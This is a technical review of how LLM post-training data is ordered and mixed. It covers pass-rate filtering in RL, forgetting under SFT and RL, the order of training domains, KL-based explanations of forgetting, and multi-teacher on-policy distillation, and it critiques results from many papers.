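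Ding and Ye's largest model had 7 billion weights, and all their runs used LoRA. Their examples had at most 512 tokens, so the results don't cover long chains of thought. Ordering may also matter less as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) found that sorting pretraining text by linguistic scores made training more stable for models with up to 160 million weights, but the differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million. In Ding and Ye's runs, however, the 7B model gained more than the 1.5B model on both tasks.

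### Medium difficulty in reinforcement learning

Difficulty matters more directly in RL, because the model learns only from its own attempts. Suppose it tries a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the weights. In SFT, a model can learn even from a problem it never solves, because the dataset supplies the answer.

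The variance of the reward measures how much a model can learn from a problem. For a pass rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this result to justify training on problems of intermediate difficulty. With the usual scaling of rewards, the size of the update follows the square root of the variance, according to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026). If the model attempts a problem eight times with a pass rate of 0.9, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time, and the computation spent on them is wasted.

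Developers therefore filter problems by pass rate. *ScRPO* (2025) keeps only those with a pass rate between 0.33 and 0.66. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a looser filter, which after each epoch removes problems the model solved every time or never solved. It puts back 10% of the never-solved problems, since the model may learn to solve them later, and 1% of the always-solved ones, to limit forgetting. Putting unsolved problems back can work because training on other problems can also improve the model's performance on them. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), performance improved as much on software-repair tasks outside the training set as on the tasks in it.

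The ZTE team compared several filters, using 10,000 problems in each run and averaging over 11 benchmarks:

| Problems used for RL | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 59.89 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 60.24 |
| Easy only (0.5 or more, below 1) | 59.44 |
| Hard only (above 0, below 0.5) | 60.74 |
| Easy, then hard | 60.41 |

Hard problems alone did slightly better than easy ones followed by hard ones. The ZTE team suggests that a model of only 8 billion weights gains more from concentrated training on hard problems. But the five scores span only 1.3 points, with one run per filter. The team's main SFT model averaged 60.99, so if these runs started from that model, as the final RL run did, all five slightly lowered its average score.

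The filter is also imprecise because it estimates the pass rate from only a few attempts. The team used five attempts for mathematics and instruction following, so a problem that the model solves 20% of the time would fail all five about a third of the time and look unsolvable. Code problems had only two attempts, so their pass rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The hard-only filter, as described, would have removed every code problem, yet the run that used it had the highest LiveCodeBench score of the five runs.

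## Training abilities one after another

Developers often train a model on one whole domain after another. They may want to add an ability to a finished model, or they may find that mathematics and code need different training settings. Each new stage can cause forgetting, as it did in Dong and colleagues' SFT experiment.

### Forgetting in supervised fine-tuning

Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, measured forgetting in Flan-T5-Base, an instruction-tuned model with 250 million weights. The old task was natural-language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the new task was solving linear equations with one unknown. Each training set had 392,702 examples, and each run lasted three epochs.

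| Training data | Share of inference examples | Equations solved | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15 parts mathematics to 1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| Equal parts | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Inference only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Training on mathematics alone quickly wiped out most of the model's inference accuracy, which was below 40% after 1,000 of about 4,600 updates. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so the model's score of 16.5% suggests that it often wrote something other than a label, perhaps a number. Some of the loss may therefore come from a change in output format, as with the lower code scores after training on mathematics.

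Mixing in inference examples prevented the collapse at every ratio. Even the smallest share supplied about 26,000 inference examples per epoch, far more than the 508 specialised examples that Dong and colleagues replayed in dual-stage mixed fine-tuning. The experiment tested only the ability included in the mix, although Reynolds concludes that mixing preserves general language understanding. Testing a third ability, such as translation, would have shown whether mixing also protects abilities left out of the mix.

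The claim that mixing does not reduce mathematics performance is also weak, because the model hardly learned the task. A version of Flan-T5 about three times larger, trained on two million equations, solved 90.8% of them. Reynolds ran each configuration once, and the mixed runs made more updates than the mathematics run because they added the inference examples to the full mathematics set.

### Reinforcement learning in either order

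RL can also cause forgetting, and the size of the loss depends on which domain comes first. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a common RL method that compares each response with the model's other responses to the same prompt. They used 5,000 problems from each of four domains:

- **Mathematics:** competition-style problems, tested on MATH-500.
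- **Science:** multiple-choice questions, tested on GPQA.
- **Logic:** knights-and-knaves problems, tested on 700 new ones.
- **Puzzles:** 36 other kinds of puzzle, tested on new examples.

Each stage lasted 15 epochs, or about 290 updates, with eight attempts per problem. RL on any one domain raised the MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Logic scores rose by 77 points after training on logic, but by no more than 13 after training on another domain.

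The researchers then trained on two domains in sequence, in both orders. These are the final scores for three of the domains:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 | |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 | |
| Mathematics, then logic | 82.2 | | 87.8 |
| Logic, then mathematics | 82.9 | | 86.0 |
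| Logic, then science | | 38.1 | 83.0 |
| Science, then logic | | 37.5 | 80.5 |

Training on mathematics after science cut the science score by 13 points, which is ordinary forgetting. The mathematics score was also 5 points lower than after training on mathematics alone. Forgetting can't explain this gap because mathematics came last, so the science stage must have made mathematics harder to learn.

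Training on science first also lowered the logic score by 7.6 points. Puzzle scores changed little whatever the training order, but adding puzzles before or after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 3 to 4 points.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports both problems in a model trained by RL on chat and mathematics in sequence. It calls the second one *rigidity*, meaning that training on one domain limits what the model can gain from the next. One possible cause is that RL makes a model's responses less varied, so its attempts at a problem are more likely to all succeed or all fail, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Neither team tested this explanation.

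### Three domains and the case for mixing

Yang and colleagues also tried every order of mathematics, science and a third domain, which was either logic or puzzles. Each cell gives the scores for mathematics, science and the third domain:

| Training | With logic as the third domain | With puzzles as the third domain |
|---|---|---|
| One domain alone | 82.8 / 38.3 / 88.1 | 82.8 / 38.3 / 20.2 |
| Third, mathematics, science | 84.0 / 36.7 / 87.3 | 82.8 / 39.3 / 19.0 |
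| Mathematics, third, science | 82.6 / 35.9 / 83.0 | 81.8 / 39.4 / 18.9 |
| Mathematics, science, third | 82.8 / 38.0 / 75.9 | 80.5 / 37.0 / 17.1 |
| Third, science, mathematics | 77.0 / 29.3 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 32.4 / 17.7 |
| Science, third, mathematics | 78.0 / 30.4 / 76.2 | 78.0 / 30.2 / 20.1 |
| Science, mathematics, third | 78.2 / 27.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 26.3 / 20.2 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 / 40.0 / 95.4 | 79.9 / 41.6 / 21.4 |

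Putting mathematics before science consistently gave higher scores in both subjects. In all six sequences with mathematics first, the mathematics score was above 80 and the science score above 35, while in the six with science first, they were below 80 and below 33.

The model scored 63.8 on logic when it trained on logic last, after science and mathematics, and 87.3 when it trained on logic first. In the 2023 SFT results, by contrast, models always did well on the domain they trained on last.

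Mixing gave the best science and logic scores, the best puzzle score and the highest average in both sets of three. It scored 2 to 3 points lower in mathematics than training on mathematics alone. Mixing therefore seems safer than choosing an order for a developer who wants all the abilities, since a bad order lowers scores far more than the best order raises them.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The science scores are consistent with five attempts at each of GPQA's 198 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points from the randomness of the answers alone. The logic results also depend on how the team measured them. The logic-only model scored 97.7 in the training logs, but the comparison with mixing uses 88.1. If 97.7 is the fairer figure, mixing didn't improve on training with logic alone. The experiment also used only one small model, which had only been pretrained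 beforehand, and the researchers haven't tested an explanation for why the order matters.

### Mathematics before code

NVIDIA had already trained stronger models in sequence to save time. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) could check 1,024 mathematical answers in about 4 seconds, but running the tests on 1,024 programs took about 550 seconds. In a mixed batch, every update would have to wait for the code tests. They therefore ran RL on about 49,000 mathematics problems, then on 8,520 programming problems.

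They started from two models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before RL | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, after mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B, before RL | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
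| 14B, after mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, after code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

Mathematics training improved the code scores, and code training also produced much higher code scores when it started from the mathematics checkpoint than when it started from the original model. Code training barely changed the mathematics scores. AIME scores changed by at most 1 point during the code stage, and the standard error from randomness in the model's answers alone is about 0.7 points with 64 attempts per question.

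Chen and colleagues contrast this with SFT, citing OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which was fine-tuned only on mathematics and scored 19.3 on LiveCodeBench v5. That model came from a separate project, so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone. Ren and colleagues' 14B model gained 17 points on LiveCodeBench from SFT on long mathematical reasoning.

Their final recipe follows mathematics and code with another mathematics stage, which allows responses of up to 32,000 tokens. They found this slightly better than finishing all the mathematics before starting code. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the same AIME scores for the final models as for models trained by RL on mathematics alone. They don't report a run with code first or with the two mixed, so the results show that mathematics followed by code works well but not that it works best.

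### From general to specialised domains

*Nemotron-Cascade* extended the sequence to five stages. It starts with *RL from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between responses, supplies the reward. Instruction following comes next, then mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. These are the scores of the 8B model that can answer with or without long reasoning, with Arena Hard as the test of chat:

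| After | Arena Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

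Most of the gain on LiveCodeBench came from RLHF, although the team had removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from that stage. The team attributes the gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which leaves the model room to finish its answers. When the team left mathematics prompts in the RLHF data, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2 points.

The team gives four reasons why this kind of sequence should cause little forgetting. The model trains on its own responses, so old behaviours keep appearing in the data as long as they earn reward. In SFT, by contrast, examples from an earlier domain disappear unless a developer replays them. RL also rewards good outcomes rather than forcing the model to copy particular tokens. Rewards in different domains mostly agree, since accurate and concise responses do well in all of them. Finally, the team kept each stage's prompts as distinct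 as it could and put general domains first, so that general habits wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

RLHF lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points across the three models. The RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's, and the preference model rewarded qualities that sometimes conflict with strict constraints. Training on instruction following then reversed the loss but lowered the Arena Hard score by 2 to 4 points. A program that checks only whether a summary has fewer than 300 words gives full marks to a bad 200-word summary.

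For the models that always reason at length, the team combined the two rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat R) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the preference score, measured relative to the model's other responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A response of average quality earns 1.5 if it meets the constraints, while even a very well-written one earns 0 if it breaks them.

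During the programming stage the model answers only programming problems, so the claim that it keeps practising old behaviours is weaker than it sounds. It gets no reward for good conversation and no correction if its conversation gets worse. Its chat ability can survive only if learning to program changes the rest of its behaviour very little, and Yang and colleagues' science and mathematics results show that RL sometimes changes a model's other behaviour a great deal.

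### A different order for a different model

For the next version of the model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the first two kinds of training. They started RL with instruction following and moved RLHF to just before the long-context, programming and software stages. They write that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the particular model behaves.

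They chose this order because instruction-following RL hurt the model's performance on open-ended chat, while their new RLHF stage, which used a different kind of preference model, had almost no effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to run RLHF second, so that it could repair the damage. The team had tried this order on the earlier 8B model and got much worse results, which supports the view that the best order doesn't carry over from one model to the next. But the SFT data and the preference model had both changed between versions, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

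The team also stopped training every domain separately. After instruction following, it trained in one stage on a mix of 55% science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output (a format-following task). These tasks have similar response lengths and checking times, so mixing them wastes little computing time. The team saw no decline on its benchmarks.

Even with this order, some abilities declined as the team added more kinds of training. Certain RL stages made reasoning shorter and less varied, which could lower mathematics scores. The team added a distillation stage to recover the losses. For mathematics, the teacher was the SFT model from before any RL. By choosing this teacher, the team indirectly acknowledged that the early RL stages hadn't improved mathematics and may have hurt it.

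### Distance from the starting model

If RL does cause less forgetting than SFT, one reason may be that it changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many settings for each method. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and HumanEval. When RL and SFT models had the same score on the new task, the RL models had lost much less on those benchmarks.

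Comparing models at the same score on the new task matters because a method that learns little will usually forget little. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, for example, RL on mathematics raised the AIME 2024 score far less than SFT on the same questions. *CFA* (2026), a study of forgetting after RL, excludes a method from its main comparison unless it gains at least 80% as much on the new task as the typical RL method.

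Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a number that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is zero when both give every response $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model makes the original's likely responses less likely. A developer can estimate it during training without testing the old abilities.

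The idea was tested thoroughly on a tiny network that had learned to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. The network was then fine-tuned only on the digits to see how its accuracy on clothing changed. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, while the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

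RL tends to keep a model close to the original because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer in its usual style with probability 0.3, and a correct answer in another style with probability 0.1. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives the two correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original, with a KL divergence of $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. SFT on a dataset written entirely in the other style would raise the divergence to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

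These distances use the reverse direction, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, because the researchers' theorem covers that direction. The theorem explains why reverse KL stays small, but the forgetting curve uses forward KL. In the small network, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation, so the mismatch probably matters little there.

Several further tests suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the training responses rather than RL itself. A model rewarded for correct responses but never penalised for wrong ones forgot about as little as it did under GRPO. A method that penalised wrong responses but took its examples from another model behaved like SFT. SFT on responses written by an RL-trained model matched RL. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

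This partly supports *Nemotron-Cascade*. Training on a model's own responses does seem to limit forgetting, but it does so by keeping the model close to where it started, which doesn't require general domains to come first. RL could also still cause forgetting if a new reward moved the model far enough. Measuring the KL divergence in Yang and colleagues' two orders of mathematics and science would test this explanation directly. If it is right, training on mathematics after science should move the model further than training on logic after science does. Shenfeld and colleagues studied only one stage of training at a time, and small changes could still add up to a large one over five stages.

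### Evidence that complicates the rule

The KL rule explains some results badly. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its earlier ability than the SFT model did, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's. The paper traced the parts of the model that the old task relied on and found that RL preserved more of them. Performance on the old task fell with each epoch of SFT, while under RL it dropped and then recovered.

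*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT can forget less than RL in a simple simulation where the starting model has only one kind of response. RL forgot less when the starting model had several kinds, which the researchers think is closer to a language model.

The match between teacher and student also seems to matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the SFT responses used to train two other models. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3 14B, which is from the same family as the teacher and beat the RL models on GPQA. This fits the idea that forgetting depends on how unlikely the model was to produce the training responses before training.

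Researchers also disagree about whether large weight changes cause forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does in every layer. The paper suggests that SFT after RL therefore overwrites what RL taught, and that this is why developers run SFT first. Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes saw large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones. The advice to run SFT first can hold whether forgetting comes from changes in the weights or in the model's outputs, since SFT would also change the outputs more.

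RL can cause forgetting even within a single domain. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and showed that the model lost solutions it had found earlier. Replaying the model's own successful attempts raised the final training reward in all six mathematics and coding settings the paper plotted. It also helped the model keep its ability to solve more of the problems, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of many tries succeeded.

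### Showing later data early

Developers can also make an ability more durable before later training begins. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and 1 billion weights in three stages. The smaller models trained first on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a target dataset, such as text about music, and finally on 200 million tokens of other text, such as chemistry. In some runs, the researchers mixed part of the target data into the first stage, pretraining.

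This *early exposure* hardly changed the loss on music right after the second stage, but it lowered the loss on music after the chemistry stage. Two models with nearly the same music loss when the developer finished training them therefore forgot different amounts later. The advantage held in four pairings of target and later data, and also at 1 billion weights.

The early-exposure models saw more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues also ran a comparison in which every model saw each music example once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of the examples into pretraining raised the loss right after the second stage but lowered it after the chemistry training. They conclude that the best split puts some of the music examples in each stage. Since they also say the final loss improved consistently with more early exposure, a middle split looks more like a compromise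 between immediate and lasting performance than the best choice for either.

They explain the effect with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product $ab$ of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a feature whose weights both start at zero can never grow. Pretraining learns only features above a certain strength. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a music feature has strength 50 in the music data. If music makes up 3% of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is $0.03 \times 50 = 1.5$, and the model learns it. With no music in pretraining, the strength is 0, and the model doesn't learn it.

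In that case, the second stage can fit the music data only by altering features that general text also uses. Chemistry text uses those features too, so the third stage overwrites them. A dedicated music feature would not be overwritten, because chemistry text never activates it. This resembles Chen, Zhu and Wang's theory that overlapping features cause interference, but here a small amount of data at the right time prevents the overlap.

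In the second stage of training, replaying 1% general text and randomly switching off parts of the network (*dropout*) each also reduced later forgetting. Results were best when these were combined with early exposure. In a model with 1 billion weights, though, replay did less to protect the target ability.

All of these results are losses on held-out text, because the models are too small for meaningful benchmark scores. The third stage was always SFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether early exposure protects an ability during RL. Developers already do something similar in midtraining, though for a different purpose.

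### Separate prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning

When SFT and RL cover the same domain, developers also have to decide whether to reuse the SFT prompts in RL. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) tested this on translating mathematics from ordinary language into Lean 4, a computer-checkable formal language. The study trained Qwen3-8B with six recipes, in which 0%, 30% or 100% of the RL prompts had already appeared in SFT, and tested the models on 495 problems from Chinese university entrance exams. Keeping the prompts separate gave better results than reusing all of them.

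A likely reason is that the model can remember the answers it saw in SFT. If all its attempts at a familiar prompt succeed, it learns nothing from that prompt. RL may also reward recall when the developer wanted to reward reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* kept the SFT and RL prompts strictly separate to prevent this. For three of its four sources of software-repair data, it used problems for SFT if DeepSeek-R1 handled them well in at least four of eight attempts, and used harder problems for RL if they still seemed solvable.

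## Training specialists separately and combining them

In 2026, many developers trained a separate specialist for each domain, then combined the specialists' abilities in one general model, which avoided the need to choose an order for the domains. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the entire mixed RL stage of its earlier training process with a stage that combines more than ten specialists.

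The usual way to combine separately trained specialists is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, in which the specialists act as teachers and score each token of one student model's own responses. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with SFT and RL. On-policy distillation corrects every token of the model's own responses. SFT also corrects every token, but on text from another source, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. RL uses the model's own responses but often gives only one score for a whole response.

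### The three stages and the loss

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a base model by SFT on data from every domain.
2. Make one copy of this model for each domain and train each copy separately by RL, with the reward and settings that suit its domain. These copies become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
3. Train one more copy of the SFT model, the student, on prompts from all the domains.

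In the third stage, the student writes a response to each prompt. The training program sends the response to the teacher for that prompt's domain, which computes the probability it would have given to each possible token at each position. The teacher doesn't write anything itself, so this step is quick. The update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering the loss

$$L = \frac{K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_T}{T}, \qquad K_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

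$T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. At position $t$, the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q_t(v)$, both given the prompt and the response so far. $K_t$ is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher at that position. The training program averages $L$ over many responses.

Comparing the full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so Ma and colleagues mainly use only the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote. Its advantage is

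$$A_t = \log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

The log of the teacher's probability over the student's replaces the reward-based advantage in the RL update. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student writes the first token, the advantage is $\log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$, and the update makes that token more likely. If it writes the second, the advantage is $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$, and the update makes that token less likely. The average over the student's own choices is $0.6 \times 0.41 - 0.4 \times 1.39 = -0.31$, which is minus the KL divergence. The estimate is therefore right on average but noisy for any single token.

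The DeepSeek team found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares probabilities across the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, it stores each teacher's last-layer hidden states and recomputes the probabilities from them when needed. It also sorts the examples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer is in GPU memory at a time.

### Distillation against five alternatives

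Ma and colleagues compared the method with five others by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, instruction following and software repair. Mixed RL trains on all three domains at once, and sequential RL trains on instruction following, then mathematics, then software repair. Offline fine-tuning is SFT on responses that the specialists generated.

The other two methods merge the specialists' weights without any further training. If $\theta_0$ is the shared SFT model and $\phi_d$ is the specialist for domain $d$, *task arithmetic* adds up the changes that each specialist's training made:

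$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_d \alpha_d\,(\phi_d - \theta_0)$$

The developer chooses the coefficients $\alpha_d$. Plain averaging of three specialists is the case where each coefficient is 1/3.

Because the domains differ in how much room they leave for improvement, the researchers rescaled each domain's score so that the SFT model gets 0 and the domain's specialist gets 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the SFT model solved 35.8% of the problems, the specialist 51.2% and the distilled model 50.4%, so its normalised score is $(50.4 - 35.8)/(51.2 - 35.8) = 0.95$. These are the normalised scores, with the domain scores calculated from the benchmark results:

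| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Offline fine-tuning | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

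Distillation has the highest average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed RL is uncertain. Mixed RL scored higher on AIME 2025 (52.7 against 51.5) and lower on AIME 2026 (63.8 against 65.3). Over 60% of distillation's lead comes from software repair, where it solved 252 of 500 problems and mixed RL solved 244. The researchers ran that test once, and the 8-problem gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 11 problems.

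The sequential result comes from only one training order, and other orders might have done better or worse. In the order tested, mathematics scores fell during the software stage. Plain averaging keeps a third of each specialist's change, which may be why it recovered about a third of the specialists' gains.

Distillation reached the teacher's level with about 25,000 to 30,000 responses per domain, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training each specialist had already taken about 150,000 to 175,000, so the whole process takes more computation than mixed RL. The practical advantage is that the specialists can train in parallel, and if one run fails or needs new settings, the developer restarts only that specialist.

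Most of the researchers work at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, which used the method for its 309-billion-weight model, MiMo-V2-Flash. The distilled version matched or beat the specialists on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 2.2 points lower on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, and 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers didn't compare it with a mixed RL model at that size.

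A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. When the researchers replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's AIME 2025 score fell from 51.5 to 45.6, about where it had started. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1. At the start, the larger model's probabilities were much further from the student's than the specialist's were (a KL divergence of 0.19 per token, against 0.04). Many of the student's own tokens were unlikely under the new teacher, so the updates mostly discouraged what the student wrote without teaching it an alternative it could reach.

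This is a strong reason to start every specialist from the same model as the student. Doing so also allows the process to be repeated. The researchers trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled model and then distilled again, which raised the normalised average from 0.937 to 0.986.

### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

A developer who has already trained a model in sequence can use the same method to recover lost abilities. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes using it as a final stage after several rounds of RL. The teachers are the checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from each teacher's training data. The team needed only one response per prompt, compared with 32 in its reasoning RL, because the advantage is calculated from the teacher rather than by comparing several responses.

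In the distillation stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues used three teachers: the SFT model for mathematics, a checkpoint trained on human preferences, and another trained on instruction following, science and tool use. Distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 updates, matching the teacher, while 25 updates of ordinary RL reached 91.0. On the hard prompts of Arena Hard, 52 updates of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 updates of preference RL raised it only to 80.7. As in the Xiaomi comparison, these update counts leave out the training of the preference teacher.

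NVIDIA's later model uses an earlier version of the student to preserve abilities rather than recover lost ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two stages of distillation. In the second, the first-stage model replaces the reasoning and agent teachers on their prompts, so that the student keeps those abilities as training continues.

Saving a checkpoint after every stage may not be necessary. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights five domains in turn: logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. Without protection against forgetting, its average score on 14 benchmarks was 6.2 points below that of a model that learned from all five specialists at once. Qiu also tried replaying prompts from earlier domains in each stage, with the student from the previous stage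 as their teacher. This recovered 5.8 points with seven replay updates per earlier domain in each stage. A final recovery stage taught by all the saved checkpoints recovered 5.9 points.

This kind of replay needs only the latest model and the old prompts, but the total compute it uses grows with the square of the number of stages. It also led to a lower score on the newest domain than a smaller replay budget shared among all the earlier domains.

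### Short answers and the share of tokens

With distillation, developers don't have to choose a training order, but the student still trains on a mix. DeepSeek assigns a weight to each teacher, and the GLM-5 team mixes its prompts "in appropriate proportions" without saying what those are. A developer might expect equal numbers of prompts to give each domain an equal share of the training.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, showed how far wrong this can go. They combined specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that affected the weights. Its responses averaged 409 tokens, while those for mathematics and code averaged about 10,500, and the loss was an average over all tokens in a batch. If $n_d$ is the number of prompts from domain $d$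 and $\ell_d$ is their average response length, the domain's share is

$$s_d = \frac{n_d\,\ell_d}{\sum_j n_j\,\ell_j}$$

Changing only the mix of prompts is a poor remedy because, at these lengths, about 93% of them would have to come from instruction following to give it a third of the tokens. The team instead multiplied each token's loss by $\frac{1}{3}/s_d$, which weights instruction-following tokens by about 33 and the others by about 0.7. This raised the average over six benchmarks from 28.05 to 29.22, almost entirely through better instruction following.

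They also tested whether the teachers contradicted each other by comparing the probabilities that the three teachers gave each token. The highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest for only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement from the loss lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.75 points. Conflict between teachers therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the student fell short.

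Ma and colleagues' formula divides the loss by the length of each response, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If their software does the same, this may help explain why plain distillation did well in their experiment but poorly in this one.

### Unequal learning speeds

Equal token shares didn't keep the teachers' contributions to the update equal for long. The size of an update also depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and the student matched some teachers faster than others. With token shares balanced, instruction following's share of the total update fell from 48.7% to about 9% within 25 steps.

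Gao and colleagues gave more weight to domains where the student and teacher disagreed more, which added 0.7 points. They had first tried giving more weight to domains whose updates were shrinking, but updates shrink when the student is close to its teacher. The extra weight brought the student closer still, which raised the weight again, and training broke down at step 74. Their third change recomputes the student's probabilities before each update when several updates use the same batch of responses. With all three changes, the model scored 31.24.

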